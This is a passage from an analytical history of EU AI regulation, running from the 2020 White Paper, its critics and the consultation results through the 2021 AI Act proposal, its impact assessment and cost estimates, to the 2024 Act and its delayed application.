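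For all other AI, the Commission suggested a voluntary quality label. Companies could choose whether to apply for it, but its requirements would become binding once they used it. Existing laws on matters such as data protection and discrimination would still apply to every system.

### Coeckelbergh and Metzinger's criticism

In April 2020 two members of the expert group reviewed the White Paper in the German press. They were Thomas Metzinger, who had already accused industry of ethics washing, and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna. *Und was ist mit der Ethik?* ("And what about ethics?") called the prior conformity assessment the White Paper's strongest proposal, because it encourages developers to consider ethics while they are still building a system. The review also welcomed the attention to climate change and found the continued emphasis on trustworthiness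 "ethically laudable", though it repeated Metzinger's objection that only people can be trustworthy.

They also praised the Commission for recognising "mental safety risks", and cited Facebook as a company that endangers its users' mental health. This praise was generous, because the White Paper mentions such risks once, in a summary of possible changes to product safety law, and its example is people working with humanoid robots.

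They mainly criticised the test for high-risk AI. They argued that applications easily spread from one sector to another, that risks change over time, and that a simple division into high and low risk could become a "Trojan horse" for anything not clearly marked as dangerous. These are strong objections to a fixed list of sectors, although the Commission planned to review the list periodically. Their claim that the Commission seemed to want to be tough on health and mobility while leaving the private sector alone is less convincing, because private companies make medical software and driverless cars, and the exception for recruitment covers every employer.

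The two philosophers also wrote that ethics was now "completely absent". As evidence, they cited the expert group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics, which the Commission had ignored, and the White Paper's omission of autonomous weapons. The Commission had stated that it was not dealing with military uses, but it gave no reason. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh asked whether the arms industry had intervened, but offered no evidence that it had.

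They were most bitter about how the Commission had treated the group. It had written the White Paper without the group's direct input and had not sent the members a copy, so they read about it in the press. They concluded that the few ethicists among the 52 had been "nothing but a fig leaf". The complaint about procedure seems justified, but the Commission had not ignored the group's work. The White Paper refers to the group's definition of AI, lists its seven requirements and uses the results of its pilot.

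### Who answered the consultation, and what they wanted

The Commission opened a public consultation on the day it published the White Paper and extended the deadline from 19 May to 14 June 2020. It reported over 1,200 responses to its online questionnaire. *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), a notice from the electronics industry association AENEAS, gives a total of over 1,250 because it includes position papers submitted without a questionnaire.

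The consultation received 1,215 questionnaires. Individual citizens submitted 406, companies and business associations 352, civil society organisations (including trade unions) 160, academic and research institutions 152, and public authorities 73. Another 72 respondents chose "other". Business accounted for 29% of the replies, compared with about half of the seats in the expert group.

The investment plans were popular. AENEAS reports that 90% of respondents considered action on skills important or very important, and 88% said the same of support for research and innovation. The main results show that opinions on the rules were more divided.

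| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Does the EU need new legislation to deal with the concerns about AI? | a new law, 42%; changes to existing law, 33%; current law is enough, 3%; other view, 18%; no opinion, 4% |
| Should new binding requirements apply only to high-risk AI? | yes, 42.5%; doubtful, 30.6%; other view or no opinion, about 27% |
| What should happen to remote biometric identification in public places? | general ban, 28%; no use until there are specific EU guidelines or laws, 29%; use in certain cases under conditions, 15%; further requirements on top of those proposed, 4.5%; no further rules, 6%; no opinion, 17% |

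*Commission* (Wahl, 2020), a news item on the criminal law site eucrim, also includes the figures on high-risk AI. Among business respondents, 55% wanted to limit the requirements to high-risk AI, well above the overall share. Businesses were also more likely than others to accept biometric identification under conditions, or to have no opinion on it.

The respondents chose themselves, so these percentages don't estimate what Europeans thought. People who already worried about AI, or had a commercial interest in it, were more likely to hear of the consultation and spend time on it. An association speaking for thousands of companies also counted the same as a single citizen. A sample like this is better for learning what arguments exist and what positions organised groups take.

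Only 3% of respondents, fewer than 40, thought current law was enough. Even if all of them had been businesses, they would have made up only about a tenth of the businesses that replied. This result is hard to explain away, because companies that wanted to keep the existing law had good reason to defend it, and very few did. The results on biometric identification are also awkward for the Commission, since 57% wanted either a ban or no use until specific EU rules existed. The second position is close to the moratorium that the Commission had dropped.

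The written submissions show more clearly what the two sides meant by regulation. The trade association DigitalEurope, which had seen little need for stricter laws in 2018, welcomed the White Paper in its response and proposed a "balanced yet effective AI regulatory framework" (DigitalEurope, 2020). European Business Review reported that Access Now asked for outright bans on indiscriminate biometric surveillance, on software that reads emotions from faces and on some uses of AI at borders.

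The European Commission had previously left open whether there would be a law. When it published the results on 17 July 2020, it announced that it would analyse the replies in depth, carry out an impact assessment and then present a regulatory proposal.

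## The April 2021 proposal for an AI Act

DG CNECT took nine months to get from the consultation results to a draft law, while Parliament and the national governments pressed for one. In October 2020 the European Council asked for a clear definition of high-risk AI, and Parliament sent the Commission its own recommendations for a law on AI ethics. On 21 April 2021 the Commission published the proposal and its *Impact Assessment of the Regulation on Artificial intelligence* (2021), which sets out the case for a law and compares the policy options.

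### Choosing between five options

The lightest option was a voluntary label for trustworthy AI. Another was a separate law for each problem, such as one for recruitment software and one for deep fakes. The Commission could also set binding requirements for high-risk AI only, with or without voluntary codes of conduct for all other AI. The strictest option was to apply the same requirements to every AI system.

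DG CNECT rejected the label because the makers of the riskiest systems could choose not to apply for it. Separate laws could fit each use closely, but they would take a long time and might define AI in different ways. The department conceded that requirements for all AI would protect people best, but estimated that they would cost companies about €3 billion in 2025, much of it for systems that posed little or no risk. It therefore chose binding requirements for high-risk AI, with voluntary codes for the rest.

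According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), industry and public authorities agreed with limiting the requirements to high-risk AI, while citizens and civil society were more likely to disagree. The proposal kept this limit, as industry wanted. It dropped the White Paper's quality label for other AI, although officials from 14 member states had asked for one. DG CNECT thought the label would be too expensive for small companies and easy to confuse with the CE mark, the sign on products that meet EU safety rules.

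The department also dropped the White Paper's two-part test for high-risk AI. It found broad sectors "not really helpful", because a court's document management system may be harmless even though justice is a sensitive sector. Instead it screened individual uses, starting from 132 that an international standards body had collected. Its criteria included how many people a system could affect, whether they could opt out, and whether anyone could reverse the outcome. It admitted that representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce, so its list of high-risk uses depended heavily on judgement.

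### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board and the cost estimates

Before the Commission proposes a major law, its Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the quality of the impact assessment. DG CNECT submitted a draft on 18 November 2020 and received a negative opinion after a meeting on 16 December. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains this opinion and the positive one that followed.

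The Board found it unclear how the law would fit with planned rules on liability for damage caused by AI. It complained that the department had described the legal form of each option but not its precise content, and had not explained why it discarded some options. It wanted a "firm justification" for choosing four prohibited practices, and asked how anyone could reliably identify high risks in complex, unpredictable systems. It also asked how a changing list of high-risk uses could give companies legal certainty, and whether the costs might keep small companies out of the market.

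DG CNECT resubmitted the assessment on 23 February 2021. This time the Board approved it, but still objected that the department had not justified its cost figures or given their sources. The Board also asked why the figures differed from those in the supporting study, which Andrea Renda, a former member of the expert group, had led for the Commission.

The published assessment shows how the department arrived at its estimate. For an average AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, it started with five costs:

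| Requirement | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |

These costs add up to about €29,300 per system. DG CNECT excluded robustness, because a company has to make sure its product works anyway, and human oversight, because the organisation using the system pays for that. This left about €10,800. It then deducted roughly a third for other work that companies would do without a law, and arrived at €6,000 to €7,000 per system. It expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk, and estimated a total cost of €100 million to €500 million by 2025.

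Each deduction is defensible, but together they cut the figure by more than three quarters. An employer or hospital would still have to pay for human oversight, which the department estimated at €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The benefits are even less certain, because the table attached to the Board's second opinion gives no figures for them. The Commission's claim that the benefits justified the costs was therefore a political judgement, though a reasonable one when the benefit is less discrimination.

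Parts of the drafting record are not public. The Board sent its more technical comments directly to DG CNECT, and a January 2021 draft of the law is known only because it leaked. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compared the leak with the final proposal and found an important change in the rules on human oversight. In the leaked draft, people overseeing a high-risk system had to be able to reject its output "without any reason to fear negative consequences", a freedom similar to the one the expert group had wanted for workers in 2018. The final proposal instead left employers and other users to organise the oversight. The published documents do not show who asked for this change.

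### What the Commission proposed

The proposal regulated AI according to risk, banning the riskiest uses and leaving the least risky to voluntary codes. Two of the four bans concerned manipulation, one through subliminal techniques and the other by exploiting people's age or disability. The other two covered social scoring by public authorities and live biometric identification by the police in public places.

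The bans on manipulation were very narrow, because they applied only to systems likely to cause physical or psychological harm. At a briefing, an official from DG CNECT gave the example of an inaudible sound that makes lorry drivers drive for longer than is safe. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote that such examples "border on the fantastical". They pointed out that harm often builds up gradually, without any single event serious enough to prove a violation, and that EU consumer law already prohibited much of what these bans covered.

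Under the proposal, an AI system was high-risk if it was, or was part of, a product that already needed an independent safety check, such as a medical device, lift or toy. It was also high-risk if its use was on a list covering eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democracy. The Commission could later add uses within these areas, unless Parliament or the Council objected, but it could not add new areas.

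The CV-ranking software described earlier would be high-risk because recruitment was on the list. Its developer would have to manage risks throughout the system's life, use relevant and representative training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the software so that a person could oversee it. The proposal also addressed a conflict that the Ethics Guidelines had left to developers, by allowing them to use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect bias.

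The Commission borrowed the procedure from EU product safety law. The developer would check that the software met the requirements, attach the CE mark and register the system in a public EU database. It could then sell the software in every member state. The White Paper had suggested that independent bodies might do the checking, but under the proposal developers of most listed systems would check their own. The main exception was remote biometric identification, and even there developers could check their own systems once there were official technical standards to follow. DG CNECT argued that few people yet had the expertise to audit AI.

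This looks like a return to the expert group's assessment list, which developers also filled in themselves. But the proposal would let national authorities inspect the documentation and even the source code, order a company to withdraw a system, and impose fines. The highest fines, for using banned AI or breaking the data rules, would be €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was greater. A European AI Board would coordinate the national authorities.

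The proposal set transparency duties for some systems, whether or not they were high-risk. People had to be told when they were dealing with a chatbot or when a system was reading their emotions, and users had to label deep fakes, with some exceptions. For all other AI, the Commission would only encourage companies to adopt codes of conduct.

### What became of the seven requirements

The proposal turned parts of the seven requirements into legal duties, but almost entirely for high-risk systems.

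| Ethics Guidelines | White Paper | 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | human oversight, stricter for some uses than others | providers must make oversight possible; users must follow their instructions |
| Technical robustness and safety | robustness and accuracy | accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | requirements for training data | duties on data quality; privacy left to existing law |
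| Transparency | information for users | instructions for users; disclosure for chatbots and some other systems |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | representative training data | no duty of its own; data rules address bias, and voluntary codes may cover diversity and accessibility |
| Societal and environmental well-being | a possible principle for investment | no duty; voluntary codes may cover it |
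| Accountability | record-keeping and checks before sale | documentation, logs and conformity assessment; redress left to other laws |

Five of the seven requirements each have a recognisable legal duty in the proposal. The proposal only partly covers diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, because following its data rules can reveal that a system disadvantages women, but the rules don't require the system's makers to consult the people it affects.

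Societal and environmental well-being became entirely voluntary. In the impact assessment, the Commission called it "too vague for a legal act and too difficult to operationalise". It gave the same reason for leaving out gender equality and social responsibility, which Parliament had proposed. The argument is stronger for society than for the environment, because a court would struggle to decide whether a chatbot is good for society, while a company can measure the chatbot's electricity use.

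### What became of the red lines

The four uses that Metzinger had wanted to rule out met very different fates.

| Use on the original list | Result | Scope in the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | out of scope | the law would not cover AI made or used exclusively for military purposes |
| Citizen scoring | ban | public authorities may not score people's trustworthiness if this leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to disadvantages in an unrelated context |
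| Identification by facial recognition | ban with exceptions | police may not use live identification in public places, except to find victims, prevent serious threats or find suspects in serious crimes |
| Covert AI | disclosure | people must know that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious or the law allows secrecy to fight crime |

DG CNECT brought back the disputed term in the impact assessment, writing that it wanted to set "clear red lines". For the ban on scoring, it cited the expert group's June 2019 recommendation and similar demands from Parliament and more than 60 campaigning organisations. This is the clearest case of an idea passing from the group into the draft law. Private companies could still score people, even where they controlled essential services.

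The ban on biometric identification had larger gaps. It did not cover the analysis of recorded footage, so police could still identify protesters after a demonstration. It also left out private companies and online spaces, though data protection law still applied to them. EU companies could sell systems abroad that European police would not be allowed to use. Campaigners wanted a complete ban, but DG CNECT rejected this because police might need the technology, for example against an imminent terrorist attack. The EU's data protection authorities nevertheless called for a general ban two months after the proposal came out.

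The Commission explained that the proposal left out military AI because it belonged to the EU's foreign and security policy, which has its own legal basis. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh had found no such explanation in the White Paper. The department also considered banning predictive policing and the use of AI in border control and the allocation of benefits. It decided that such systems could be useful with safeguards and put them on the high-risk list instead.

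### First reactions

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought it sensible to have different rules for different levels of risk, but worried about enforcement. Developers would mostly check their own systems, in practice against technical standards written by two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC. A company that followed such a standard could presume that it complied with the law. Parliament had no binding veto over the standards, and consumer groups often lacked the money and expertise to help write them. They concluded that most of the real rule-making would happen in the writing of these standards. If they are right, a standards committee might decide, for example, how well a hiring tool's training data must represent ethnic minorities.

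Their other main concern was that the law could prevent member states from making stricter rules of their own. EU law can set a minimum that countries are free to exceed, or it can set the same level for everyone, which lawyers call maximum harmonisation. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius feared that the proposal would set a single level and block legitimate national policies on AI. The impact assessment supports their reading, because DG CNECT wanted low-risk AI to be "shielded from potentially diverging national regulations". Uniform rules make it easier for a small company to sell abroad, but the EU would impose almost no duties on low-risk AI and might also stop national governments from imposing any.

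DigitalEurope (2021) welcomed the proposal in August and mentioned its own part in the expert group's work. It supported the focus on high-risk uses. It also accepted bans on particularly harmful practices, provided the law defined them clearly, although the association's head had reportedly helped to remove the red lines from the Ethics Guidelines.

DigitalEurope objected to the details of the proposal. It argued that the definition of AI was so broad that it included ordinary statistical and search methods, and that compliance costs would be "extremely high", especially for small companies. It also wanted the organisations using AI systems to take on more of the duties, because developers could not foresee every use. It considered the demand for data "free of errors and complete" almost impossible to meet. This last complaint is overstated because, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note,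 data only had to be sufficiently accurate and complete for the system's purpose. The complaint about the definition is more convincing. A broad definition would also bring more software under the EU's limits on what member states can regulate, which makes the problem of national rules worse.

### From the Ethics Guidelines to the 2024 Act

Five years after the proposal, *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026) compared the Ethics Guidelines with the AI Act of 2024 and the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is a voluntary text that helps the makers of models such as those behind ChatGPT comply with the Act. The two political scientists looked for "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared visions of the future that technology should bring about. They read the three texts closely and coded passages under eight headings, including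 the future each text describes, the risks it identifies and the actors it makes responsible.

They found "a gradual evolution rather than a rupture". All three texts treat AI as broadly beneficial, with risks that Europe can manage, and present Europe as a leader. But the expert group had warned against box-ticking, included social and environmental well-being, and wanted a wide range of people to take part. The code of practice largely reduces ethics to documents, tests and reports by the companies themselves. The researchers argue that this gives large technology companies a role in governing their own products. They call the EU's undefined promise of "human-centric" AI "political bullshit", because it hides conflicts of interest between those companies and everyone else.

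The comparison is useful, but the three texts serve different purposes. Ethics guidelines discuss values at greater length than a code on how companies should document a model, and Oleart and Flores Moleón acknowledge that the documents are not equivalent. Their method also can't show who caused the changes. They did not analyse the White Paper or the 2021 proposal, so they missed the stage at which the Commission made well-being voluntary and explained why. They go too far in claiming that the Act never acknowledges AI's environmental impact, since it requires makers of general-purpose models to document the models' known or estimated energy consumption.

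In recital 27 of the 2024 Act, part of its non-binding preamble, the legislators referred to the Ethics Guidelines by name and wrote that "it is important to recall" them. The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to August 2028. One reason for the delays was that the technical standards were late. In 2021 DG CNECT had expected many of them to be ready within three to four years.
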